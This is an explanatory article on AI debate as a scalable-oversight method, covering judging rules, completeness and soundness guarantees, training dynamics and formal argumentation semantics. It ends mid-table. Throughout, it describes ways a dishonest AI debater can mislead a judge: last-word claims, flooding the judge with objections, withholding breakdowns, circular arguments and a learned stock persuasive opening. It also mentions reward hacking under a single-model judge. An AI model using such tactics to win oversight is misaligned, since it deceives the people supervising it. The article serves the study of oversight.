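# Judging rules for AI debate and how debaters can exploit them

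## How an AI debate is played and what the judging rule has to achieve

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who is either a person or a model that imitates one, and the judge picks a winner. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training pushes both systems towards whatever earned the reward. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do or check alone.

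Ordinary training from human feedback works as long as a person can recognise a good result on sight. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a simulated robot has done one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks where people cannot judge the result this way, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong and need checking. The paper uses the board game Go as its model for handling this chain of checks. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch the program play out the position against a copy of itself and count the score at the end.

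### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The payoff is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

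The judge needs instructions for step 4. In the sample instructions from Irving and his co-authors, the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". Nobody assigns the debaters sides, so both may give the same answer and neither has to lie.

"AI safety via debate" uses the running example of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned the passport. Debaters also may not switch to a new answer. If Alice answers Bali with "Hawaii", she should lose, because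 Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

This debate leaves out nearly everything about the two places, such as the beaches, the February weather and the cost. The full case for an answer is a tree in which every statement branches into all the possible replies to it, and it is far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree, which can represent the whole because the debaters choose it. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, and if Bob had a better reply than the expedited service, he would have used that. When a skilled debater loses on the path she chose, her other paths were probably no better. The same transcript would be poor evidence if the debaters were weak, because they might have missed a better move.

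*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one system that writes a large code change and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library runs in production, which the judge can look up without understanding the code.

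Competitive debaters lose marks for every opposing argument they leave unanswered, but a debater in the 2018 game needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. Otherwise the debate would again have to cover the whole tree. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still want to believe Bob.

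### Why lying should be the harder side

The proposal rests on a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The hope is that a lie needs further lies to support it. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to say it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. The proposal stresses that whether the claim holds for a given judge and type of question is an empirical matter.

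"AI safety via debate" reports a small test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a six-pixel debate, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Under the judging rule for that debate, both debaters had to name their digit in advance, and the judge compared only those two digits. A second rule let the liar name nothing in advance and win on any wrong guess by the judge. With the same images and classifier, this rule lowered the honest debater's win rate to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. Because the debaters could not falsify pixels, the test provides evidence about misleading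 selections of true evidence but little about false statements.

### The PSPACE argument

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require. The model replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The aim is to determine how hard a question H can settle by judging their debate.

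Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P, which a fast program can solve. If one AI system can give H a piece of evidence x, H can settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" These questions make up the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found, like a completed sudoku. If an opponent then sees x and replies with y, the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts whatever y is, in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the original question. Alice wins if she has such an x, and Bob wins if he has a reply to anything she can offer. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the chain. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof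 takes only two lines, because a textbook theorem turns every PSPACE problem into a chain of this form with a polynomial-time H at the end, and best play by both debaters determines whether the chain is true.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half, and she says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second figure again. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16, Bob picks 15–16, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15 and Alice loses. The judge only had to add pairs of numbers and test one number for primality. Alice cannot get rid of the error, because every halving leaves her with a false total in at least one half. For the primes up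 to 2 to the power 1,000, which no judge could count, the same procedure takes a thousand halvings.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have since calculated how little of the transcript such a judge must read. One debater writes down every step of a computation. The other points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge reads only the pointer, the disputed value and the two values that went into it. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. They also prove that every problem debate can decide efficiently has a debate in which the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

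These proofs depend on two assumptions. The first is that the debaters have no computational limits, so the opponent finds any flaw in an argument. Real systems have limits, and some false arguments contain flaws that neither side can find. The second is that the judge never gets the final check wrong. This is reasonable for a primality test, but a human judge may have to decide whether a conclusion follows from three agreed premises in a branch of mathematics he has never studied. Irving and colleagues thought people might manage this, since one can check the form of an inference without knowing what its terms mean, but they admitted that the idea would leave readers uneasy. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They presented the PSPACE result as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve every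 problem in PSPACE.

A few mistaken verdicts can multiply the number of wrong answers debaters give. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who must learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. They constructed problems on which debaters can keep to at most d wrong answers in total if the judge is infallible, but k mistaken verdicts force a number of wrong answers that grows in proportion to d times k. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k errors in those answers cause only about k extra mistakes, plus some smaller terms. The debaters in this result cooperate, so the extra wrong answers do not come from anyone exploiting the judge's errors.

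### Protocol, judging rule and structural exploits

The debate protocol is the full set of rules. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, split it into parts that a designer can set separately: the legal answers, the language of the debate, the statements allowed at each point, the condition that ends the debate, which fact the judge checks afterwards, and the payoffs. The judging rule covers the last two and turns a finished transcript into a verdict. The win condition is the state of the transcript that this rule counts as a win. In Go, the protocol includes taking turns and the legal moves, the judging rule is to count the score, and the win condition is to have more points. In the prime-counting debate, Bob's win condition is to reach a single number on which Alice's claim is false.

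In a debate in ordinary language, the judge has to enforce some of the rules as well as decide the winner. Kovařík and Carey point out that software can stop a debater from repeating a sentence, but a judge is needed to recognize when the debater makes the same point in new words.

A structural exploit is a way of winning that works about as well for a false claim as for a true one. Suppose the judge awards the holiday debate to whoever has more objections still standing at the end. Raising an objection takes one sentence, and answering it takes three or four. If both debaters have equal space, the one who only attacks will finish ahead, whether that is Bob arguing for Bali or Alice arguing for Alaska. A lie that succeeds because the judge already believed it is a different problem, since it depends on the topic and another judge might catch it. The objection trick carries over from one question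 to the next, so debaters trained on many questions are likely to learn it.

### What a good protocol guarantees

A designer wants to be able to prove two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater with a true claim can win. If Alice's count of the primes is right, she can win whichever half Bob chooses. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat a debater with a false claim. If Alice's count is off by one, Bob can trace the error to a single number. Either property is easy to get without the other. For example, a judge who always sides with Alice gives perfect completeness but no soundness.

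Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, state the two requirements as probabilities. When the claim is true, an honest first debater must win with probability at least c against any opponent. When it is false, the first debater must win with probability at most s against an honest opponent, whatever strategy it uses. c must be above one half and s below it. Given a fixed gap between them, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer. Their definition also caps the honest debater's running time, which the 2018 version did not, and leaves the dishonest debater's uncapped. This makes the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" precise enough to prove or disprove.

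Completeness and soundness concern what an honest debater could achieve. To work out what a debater who only wants to win will do, researchers use game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. For example, Alice names the best destination, Bob gives the strongest possible reply, and neither would do better by switching while the other's strategy stays the same. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. Honesty would be dominant for Alice if it gave her the best chance of winning against a skilled liar, a clumsy liar and an honest opponent alike. Dominance is more useful during training, when the opponent is usually far from playing well, but it is much harder to achieve.

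Most guarantees are therefore about equilibria. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to a correct answer. Requiring only some equilibrium to do so would be too weak. If the judge tosses a coin, for example, no debater can gain by changing strategy, so any pair of debaters is in equilibrium, whether they are honest or lying. In their 2026 work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a variant called the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one debater commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. They need this order because they build the second debater's winning strategy from the first debater's, which must already be fixed.

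### What training adds

Training strengthens whatever behavior came before a win. The designers have no independent measure of honesty to reward, so the reward depends entirely on the verdict, and a debater that wins through an exploit receives the same reward as one that wins by being right. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, Amodei and Irving acknowledged that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, is not guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements. The longer paper describes one way it could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to point out, lose the habit of pointing them out. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

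Lechner and colleagues give an example in which training gets stuck on a wrong answer even though best play would be honest. The debate is about one question with two possible answers, and the first debater can make one of two arguments. One argument makes the judge rule for the truth whatever the reply. With the other, the verdict depends on the reply. A second debater that considers only its worst case has no reason to prefer either reply, because it loses to the unbeatable argument anyway, so it may settle on the reply that concedes the round. With probability one in four, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. It then wins every round and has no reason to change. If the second debater instead minimises its regret, meaning the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers over the whole run is at most 1.5.

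It also matters whether debates continue after training. In the 2018 design, the trained system stops after step 2, when it gives its answer, and no debate takes place. If the judging rule let wrong answers win through clever argument during training, the user receives a wrong answer with no argument to inspect. In the 2023 design of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate still runs during use, without a human judge, and the user trusts the first debater's output unless the second raises a flaw. The second debater must therefore keep raising flaws after training.

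A judging rule must therefore make truthful answers the equilibrium for the questions it is meant to handle. It must also give the debaters a useful signal before they reach that equilibrium. An untrained Alice does not know that she should split her count of the primes, and an untrained Bob cannot tell which half is wrong. If the judge can't make sense of their transcripts, neither of them learns to do better, even though perfect play would be honest.

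Finally, a real person with some coaching must be able to follow the rule, both early and late in training. Early on, many statements on both sides are false, so catching Bob in one is little evidence of whether Alice is right. Late in training, the judge has seen Alice give the right answer hundreds of times and expects Bob's objections to be wrong. He then has good reason to stop reading Bob carefully, but the rule may still require him to check each objection and rule against Alice on the rare occasion when she makes a mistake.

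## Win conditions stated in words and how each can be gamed

In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to reward the most useful true statement. This rule doesn't cover statements the judge can't check, which make up most of a debate about a hard question. In 2020 the alignment researcher Abram Demski compared several more exact rules and found a way to game each of them. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, defended another rule in reply. Their test case was a judge who has to find the sum of a long list of numbers but can only add two at a time.

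### A sum the judge cannot work out

The example comes from the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, a rival proposal in which one system predicts the judge's final belief and another looks for arguments that would change the judge's mind. For instance, the list 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8, 11 adds up to 69. A full proof takes seven additions: four for the pairs, two for the halves and one for the total. Suppose the transcript has room for only three.

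A good debate would avoid this by halving the list, as in the prime-counting example. Bob claims that the first half adds up to 33 and the second to 39, for a total of 72. The judge confirms that 33 and 39 make 72. Alice disputes the 39, so Bob claims that the two pairs in that half add up to 17 and 22. Alice disputes the 22. The judge adds the numbers in that pair, 8 and 11, and gets 19, so Bob loses. With a million numbers, the judge would do about 20 additions instead of 999,999.

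At the end of this debate, the judge has not checked the 33 or the 17, and he has seen no calculation for Alice's 69. The judging rule determines what he may conclude and whether Bob has any reason to split his total.

### Ruling for the side that seems right

The simplest rule is for the judge to read the transcript and pick the answer he thinks is more likely to be true. This rewards whatever changes an honest reader's mind. School debating contests avoid the rule because judges already have opinions on most of the topics and one debate rarely changes them, so good arguments would often go unrewarded.

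In the sum example, halving the list doesn't help a judge who distrusts the debaters, because the claim that the second half sums to 39 is as unverified as the claim that the whole list sums to 72. This distrust is justified early in training, so a debater that happens to try halving will earn no reward for it and is unlikely to try it again.

A judge who trusts the debaters creates the opposite problem. Suppose Alice answers first, Bob must give a different answer, and after long training Alice is right in 99% of debates. Her arguments for wrong answers always contain a false statement, and 5% of her arguments for right answers contain one by accident. In 10,000 debates, Bob can expose a false statement in 100 debates where Alice is wrong and in 495 where she is right. When he does, a judge who reasons correctly will still side with Alice, because the odds are nearly five to one that she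 is right. Bob therefore gains nothing by exposing false statements, and Alice has little reason to avoid them.

The designer can remove this bias towards the first speaker elsewhere in the protocol, either by assigning the debaters to opposite sides of a yes-or-no question or by hiding from the judge who answered first. But many questions have no good yes-or-no answer, and debaters may find ways to argue about who went first. Neither change helps early in training, although debaters could start by imitating human debates so that they don't have to learn to argue from scratch.

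OpenAI tried something close to this rule with people in 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes free-text debates in which human experts played the debaters and a judge tried to pick the correct answer. Even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably get it right. They struggled to track which objections a debater had answered, and the dishonest debater could often steer the conversation away from the weak part of the argument.

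### How true statements mislead a careful judge

Those judges may simply have made mistakes. Kovařík and Carey studied a judge who makes almost none, using a model they call feature debate. A world in this model is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is about the value of a function f of these features, and that value is also between 0 and 1. In the holiday debate, f could measure how good an idea a holiday in Alaska is, and the features would be facts about flights, weather and prices.

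Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers, a₁ and a₂, and then take turns revealing features, one each per round for N rounds. The model leaves out lies about features, because the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it and impose a penalty. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the different possible worlds and correctly updates his estimate of f after each revelation. If his final estimate is f̂, the first debater receives

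|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second receives the negative of this amount. Each debater therefore wants the judge's estimate to end up close to its own answer and far from the opponent's. The judge has one weakness, which is that he treats the features as if they had come up by chance and ignores the fact that the debaters selected them.

The main positive result is that the debate gives the correct answer whenever f depends on at most N features. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features, whatever the opponent does, and the judge then knows the value of f exactly. The guarantee can fail with one more feature. Suppose a claim is true only if N + 1 features all equal exactly 1, and they do. The honest debater has time to show only N of them. The dishonest debater can then win by not revealing the last one, because a judge who considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely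 gives it no chance of being exactly 1 and concludes that the claim is false.

A dishonest debater can also use true statements to waste the opponent's time. Kovařík and Carey modify f by adding a possible problem, x, and a possible fix for it, y. If x equals 1 and y does not, the value of f falls to 0. Otherwise the pair has no effect. In the actual world both equal 1, so the fix cancels the problem. The dishonest debater reveals only x. The judge thinks the fix is very unlikely, so his estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal y. A harder question could include many such pairs, or a problem that takes k separate facts to explain away.

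For example, Bob might say that the airline flying to Alaska filed for bankruptcy last month. This is true, but Alice now has to explain that the airline is still flying, that a court has approved its schedule, and that the traveller's ticket remains valid. Meanwhile, she can't make her own case. If Bob has three more such facts, the debate may end before she has addressed them all, and the judge will go with a first impression.

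Kovařík and Carey built these questions to be difficult, so the questions prove that a nearly ideal judge can be misled but don't show how often this would happen. One remedy they discuss is a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that that question could be harder to judge than the original one.

They consider high-level claims more promising. In feature debate, a debater can reveal a single number from a list but can't say that the second half adds up to 36. Proving the sum of eight numbers would take eight rounds, and the judge would have to do all the adding. High-level claims make the debate much shorter, but the judge needs a rule for when to believe them.

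### Letting unanswered statements stand

In competitive debating, the judge accepts any statement that nobody answers and rejects any statement that somebody refutes, unless the refutation is itself refuted. The judge's own opinion of the topic hardly matters. This rule rewards debaters for replying to each other and gives them credit for a true claim even when the judge can't verify it.

This rule also rewards having the last word. Suppose Alice correctly argues that the list adds up to 69, with halves of 33 and 36. In the final turn, Bob says that the first half comes to 36, which would make the total 72. The judge can't add four numbers, and Alice has no turn left to split the first half and show the mistake. Bob's statement stands because it is unanswered, so he wins. He could use this exploit on any question.

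Ending the debate at a random point can weaken the exploit, because no debater can be sure that a statement will go unanswered. But Demski points out in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that a debater whose argument has just failed may still invent a reply, since the debate might stop before the opponent can answer it. Whether this helps the debater depends on how the scoring treats concessions.

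The holiday debate also showed that a debater can win by raising more objections than the opponent has room to answer. Barnes and colleagues worried about this kind of imbalance between attack and defence. In their later rules, both debaters write at the same time, and each has to make a positive case as well as attack the other's. In formal argumentation, another version of the rule computes the winner from a graph of arguments and attacks, regardless of the order in which they appeared.

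### Punishing the first falsehood

Under another rule, the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. The opponent may help the judge recognise it by offering arguments the judge can check. If the judge catches neither debater, he decides by his honest opinion. The 2018 proposal's ban on switching answers is a step toward this rule.

This rule seems at first to solve the problem of the over-trusting judge, because he no longer asks whether Alice's false statement affected her answer and rules against her as soon as Bob exposes it. One might expect training to push the first lie later and later in the debate until no lies are left.

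A debater can avoid being caught by saying very little. Suppose Alice speaks first and falsely claims that the list adds up to 72. Bob says it adds up to 69, because the halves come to 33 and 36. Alice replies that Bob is lying and gives no details. The judge adds 33 and 36 and gets 69, but he can't tell whether either half is right. Bob could use his three additions to prove one half in full: 7 and 12 make 19, 5 and 9 make 14, and together they make 33. But this wouldn't contradict Alice, because she has said nothing about the halves.

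Bob can demand that Alice split her 72, but she has no reason to, because any split would let him trace the error down to a pair of numbers, as with the primes. If she refuses, the judge never catches her in a falsehood and has to fall back on his honest opinion. If he believes that the first speaker is usually right, Alice wins.

An honest debater has no reason to break down the sum either. If Alice had given the correct total, splitting it into 33 and 36 would have added two claims that the judge might wrongly think false. It would have gained her nothing, because under this rule the judge doesn't believe a claim just because nobody has refuted it. The halving strategy works only if the judge can accept the 33 on the grounds that Alice or Bob would have challenged it if it had been wrong.

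### Trusting claims that could have been challenged

Christiano's reply to Demski fills this gap with a rule that depends on how many steps of the debate are left. If there are no steps left, the judge uses his own best guess. If there are N + 1 steps left and neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a further debate of length N. If a debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement with one step fewer.

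For sums, this works by induction:

- With no steps left, the judge can check the sum of two numbers himself.
- With one step left, he can trust an unchallenged claim about two numbers, so he can settle the sum of four.
- With two steps left, he can trust an unchallenged claim about four numbers, so he can settle the sum of eight.

Each further step doubles the length of the list, and 19 steps are enough for a million numbers.

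Alice can no longer win by refusing to explain herself. She says the total is 72, and Bob says it is 69 because the halves come to 33 and 36. If she challenges neither half, the judge assumes that Bob could have defended both, adds them together and rules for him. If she challenges the 36, she has to claim that the second half is 39 to reach her total. If she supports the 39 with 17 and 22, Bob challenges the 22, and the judge adds 8 and 11 and gets 19. If she doesn't support it, Bob's own figures of 17 and 19 go unchallenged and she loses.

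The rule also covers Bob's last-minute claim that the first half adds up to 36. Alice had no time to challenge it, so the judge gives it no credit for being unanswered. He has to decide whether the claim is evident on its own, and it isn't, because he can't add four numbers.

Barnes and colleagues had already used a more elaborate version of this idea in their physics debates. A round went as follows:

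1. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument, also in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater either concedes or challenges the objections against its own argument.
4. If there is a challenged objection, the next round is entirely about that objection. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one.
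5. When there are no challenged objections or no rounds left, the judge decides the last round, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate.

If the debaters conceded every objection with time left, the researchers told the judge to assume that he would probably have accepted each of those objections after a debate, and that there was no obvious, convincing objection to any other claim. They also told him that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful.

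### Which objections the replies answer

Demski had asked whether debaters have a reason to justify what they say, and whether their justifications would be honest. Christiano's rule gives them a reason, because a debater who justifies an answer beats an opponent who neither justifies a different answer nor challenges the first. Christiano expected false justifications to succeed at first, until the opponent learned to challenge them. This is plausible for sums, where a false total always leads to a false pair that the judge can check.

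It is less clear how much the judge may conclude when neither debater makes a challenge. Christiano accepted that his assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end, the judge learns only that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging. He called what follows from this an open research question. A dishonest debater can exploit the rule here, because an opponent may stay silent about a flawed argument when it can't locate the flaw.

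Circular arguments raise a similar difficulty. Someone could support the false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 with the false claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and then support the second with the first. Anyone can spot a circle this short, but the discussion of *AI safety via market making* also considered circles longer than the transcript, which an opponent has no room to point out. Christiano answered that the judge is very unsure about the last claim he reads, and this uncertainty carries back to every claim that depends on it. Another suggestion was to deduct points for each extra round, so that going in circles lowers a debater's score. Both answers make it hard to win with a circular argument, but neither guarantees that the honest debater will win, because a sound argument can also be too long for the transcript and leave the judge equally unsure.

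Demski also doubts that people should judge debates this way. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he finds it strange to ask a judge to accept claims about huge computations until someone disproves them. He would rather have the judge assess each claim on its merits and use the opponent only to expose bad arguments. He says this reduces what debate can achieve from PSPACE to NP. In the sum example, the judge would again have to do all seven additions.

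Christiano was less worried about the wording. In the experiments, he and his colleagues asked judges to assume that both answers were reasonable, and the more helpful debater usually won. But judges in a small study know the researchers and want the method to work, so they may follow a vague instruction as intended. Thousands of rounds of training, however, would reward any debater that found a loophole in it.

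### Letting the debaters and the judge develop the norms

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and New York University proposed holding debates without formal rules of this kind. In their plan, summarised in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two debaters argue for assigned answers to a two-choice question in an ordinary dialogue. The judge considers the whole conversation instead of one disputed point. The designers train the judge on questions with known answers while training the debaters to convince it. If the debaters start to win by flooding the judge with objections, the judge will get those questions wrong and should learn to give less weight to how many objections there are.

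This rule again has the judge pick the side that seems right, but it reduces three weaknesses of that approach. The debaters have assigned sides, so the judge has no reason to favour whoever spoke first. Training connects his opinion to the truth. He may also leave a debate undecided. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, explained that a judge might find one debater clearer and more responsive but still give each answer a 50% chance, because the better debater had not made a complete case. A debater defending a false answer then has to overcome the opponent and also convince a demanding judge.

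The main attraction of training the judge alongside the debater is that the designers don't have to foresee every exploit. The Anthropic update gives a small example. While the judge was fixed, the debater learned a stock opening for wrong answers, in which it conceded that the correct answer might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look supported the other one. This phrasing was very effective on the judge. When the researchers began training the judge as well, the problem went away without anyone writing a rule against it.

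The experiment used reading-comprehension questions about long passages that only the debaters could see. Software marked whether each quotation came from the passage. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing the debates, stayed at about 67%, so the improvement did not come from memorising answers.

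In this experiment, each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether good norms for replying to objections would develop. It also couldn't show whether undecided debates would filter out false answers, because the judge always had to choose one. For debate to keep working as AI systems improve, judges must become more accurate when both debaters are stronger, and the experiment didn't clearly show this.

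Bowman also reported results from debates with people in every role. Most of the debaters came from New York University's competitive debating team, and they worked on the project for several hours a week over several months. Judges reached about 84% accuracy, roughly ten percentage points better than when they questioned a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer. The judges were confident and wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

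These results look much better than OpenAI's experience with free-text debate, but the tasks differed. The reading questions came with quotations that the judge could trust, while the physics puzzles required the judge to follow unfamiliar concepts. OpenAI had also aimed for more than 90% accuracy with at most ten minutes of reading, a target that the later study's 84% would have missed.

The drawback of the learned approach is that a judge who accepts only a complete case has to see every step. In the sum example he has to see all seven additions, and for a million numbers he would have to see nearly a million. Bowman acknowledged that a successful case would often be close to a proof, that debates might become very long, and that the method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a human judge. The 2018 proposal was meant to cover such cases, but he thought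 it still had theoretical problems that needed to be solved first.

Two further risks come from the judge's training. The judge practises on questions whose answers the researchers know but must then decide questions whose answers nobody knows, and Bowman described it as a big open question whether the skill would carry over. There may also be fallacies that people keep falling for however often someone corrects them, and debaters rewarded for winning would tend to use them.

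Later work has strengthened the case for training debaters, but it offers less evidence on whether a judge and debaters can develop sound norms together. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) claimed to be the first to show that training models to debate makes judges more accurate, and counted Anthropic's 2023 work among the attempts that had not shown a significant gain. In 2026, Google DeepMind used mathematics problems to compare debate training with ordinary training, in which a language-model judge rewards a single model. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the single model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell, and debate training reduced this problem.

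The judge still has to be good enough to follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges weaker than the debaters on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate worked better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. There is also no settled way to judge a debate in which both answers are wrong, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out. This is usual early in training, when the verdict has to push the debaters towards an answer that neither of them has given.

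## Deciding the winner from a graph of arguments and attacks

The judges in OpenAI's 2019 debates found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. A computer can track them if someone writes the debate down as a graph, with a point for every argument and an arrow for every attack. The judging rule then becomes a calculation that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the topic or on the order in which the arguments came up.

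The theory comes from formal argumentation, a field between logic and AI that is more than twenty years older than AI debate. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out to make precise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His opening example is an exchange between two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A says that his government cannot negotiate with B's because B's doesn't recognise it. B replies that A's government doesn't recognise B's either, which leaves neither ahead. A then calls B's government a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, A has won.

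### Sets of arguments that can defend themselves

Dung defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. The definition leaves out the content of the arguments.

Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, take an example from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury has to decide whether a boy is guilty of murder. It has five arguments:

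- A: The boy is innocent, because nobody has proved him guilty.
- B: The boy is guilty, because witness 1 is believable.
- C: The boy is guilty, because witness 2 is believable.
- D: Witness 1 is not believable, because witness 2 contradicts witness 1.
- E: Witness 2 is not believable, because witness 2 has poor eyesight.

B and C attack A, D attacks B, and E attacks C. Suppose Alice defends the boy and Bob accuses him, so A, D and E are Alice's arguments and B and C are Bob's.

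A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. The set {A, D} is conflict-free, but {A, B} is not. A set defends an argument if it contains an attack on each of that argument's attackers. D alone doesn't defend A, because C also attacks A and D doesn't attack C. D and E together do. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, as {A, D, E} does. A debater who holds an admissible set can answer every attack on it in the graph without contradicting herself.

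A graph usually has several admissible sets. Here {D}, {E}, {D, E} and even the empty set qualify as well. An argumentation semantics is a rule for choosing among them, and Dung's main ones work as follows:

- The grounded extension is the most cautious choice. It starts from the arguments that nothing attacks and adds only what those arguments defend.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if it grew any larger.
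- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

### Computing the grounded extension

Dung defines the grounded extension with a characteristic function, F. For any set of arguments S,

F(S) = the set of all arguments that S defends.

The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. In a finite graph, one finds it by starting from the empty set, ∅, and applying F until nothing new appears. In the jury example:

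1. F(∅) = {D, E}. The empty set cannot attack anything, so it defends only the arguments that have no attackers.
2. F({D, E}) = {A, D, E}. D attacks B and E attacks C, so A now has an answer to both of its attackers.
3. F({A, D, E}) = {A, D, E}. B and C stay out, because nothing in the set attacks D or E. The calculation stops.

The grounded extension contains A, D and E, so these arguments are accepted and Alice wins. It attacks B and C, so they are rejected. An argument that was neither in the extension nor attacked by it would be undecided, but this graph has none.

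A set defends everything that its subsets defend, so the sets only grow and the calculation always ends. {A, D, E} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. Dung proved that all these semantics agree whenever the graph has no endless chain of attacks, which for a finite graph means no cycles.

If one of Alice's arguments attacks ten of Bob's, it can defeat all ten, because the calculation doesn't count objections. But a single objection that she leaves unanswered defeats her. Without E, the calculation stops at {C, D}, and the boy is judged guilty even though Alice has answered witness 1. So a debater who raises more objections than the opponent has room to answer wins under this rule too.

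### Where the semantics disagree

Dung's example of two arguments that attack each other concerns Richard Nixon. One argument is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Each argument has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the grounded extension contains neither of them. There are two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and both are stable. A judging rule based on preferred or stable extensions must therefore specify whether a claim has to be in all of them or in at least one.

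In a cycle of three, each witness accuses the next of lying. Each argument has one attacker, and the only argument that could defend it is one that it attacks. The only admissible set is therefore the empty set, which makes it the only preferred extension, and there is no stable extension. Dung's example is a matchmaking problem with a love triangle, in which no arrangement of the three people would last. He concluded that the lack of a stable extension doesn't show a mistake in the framework, because the situation it describes may have no stable solution.

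The remaining case is an argument that attacks itself, such as "nobody in this debate is believable, including me". No conflict-free set can contain it. Suppose Bob uses it against Alice's claim, and no other argument attacks it. Alice's claim then cannot be in any admissible set, because the only argument that could defend her claim is Bob's self-attacking one.

The table shows who wins when Alice makes a claim and Bob challenges it. In the cycle of three, Bob attacks Alice's claim, she defends it by attacking his argument, and her claim conflicts with that defence.

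| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
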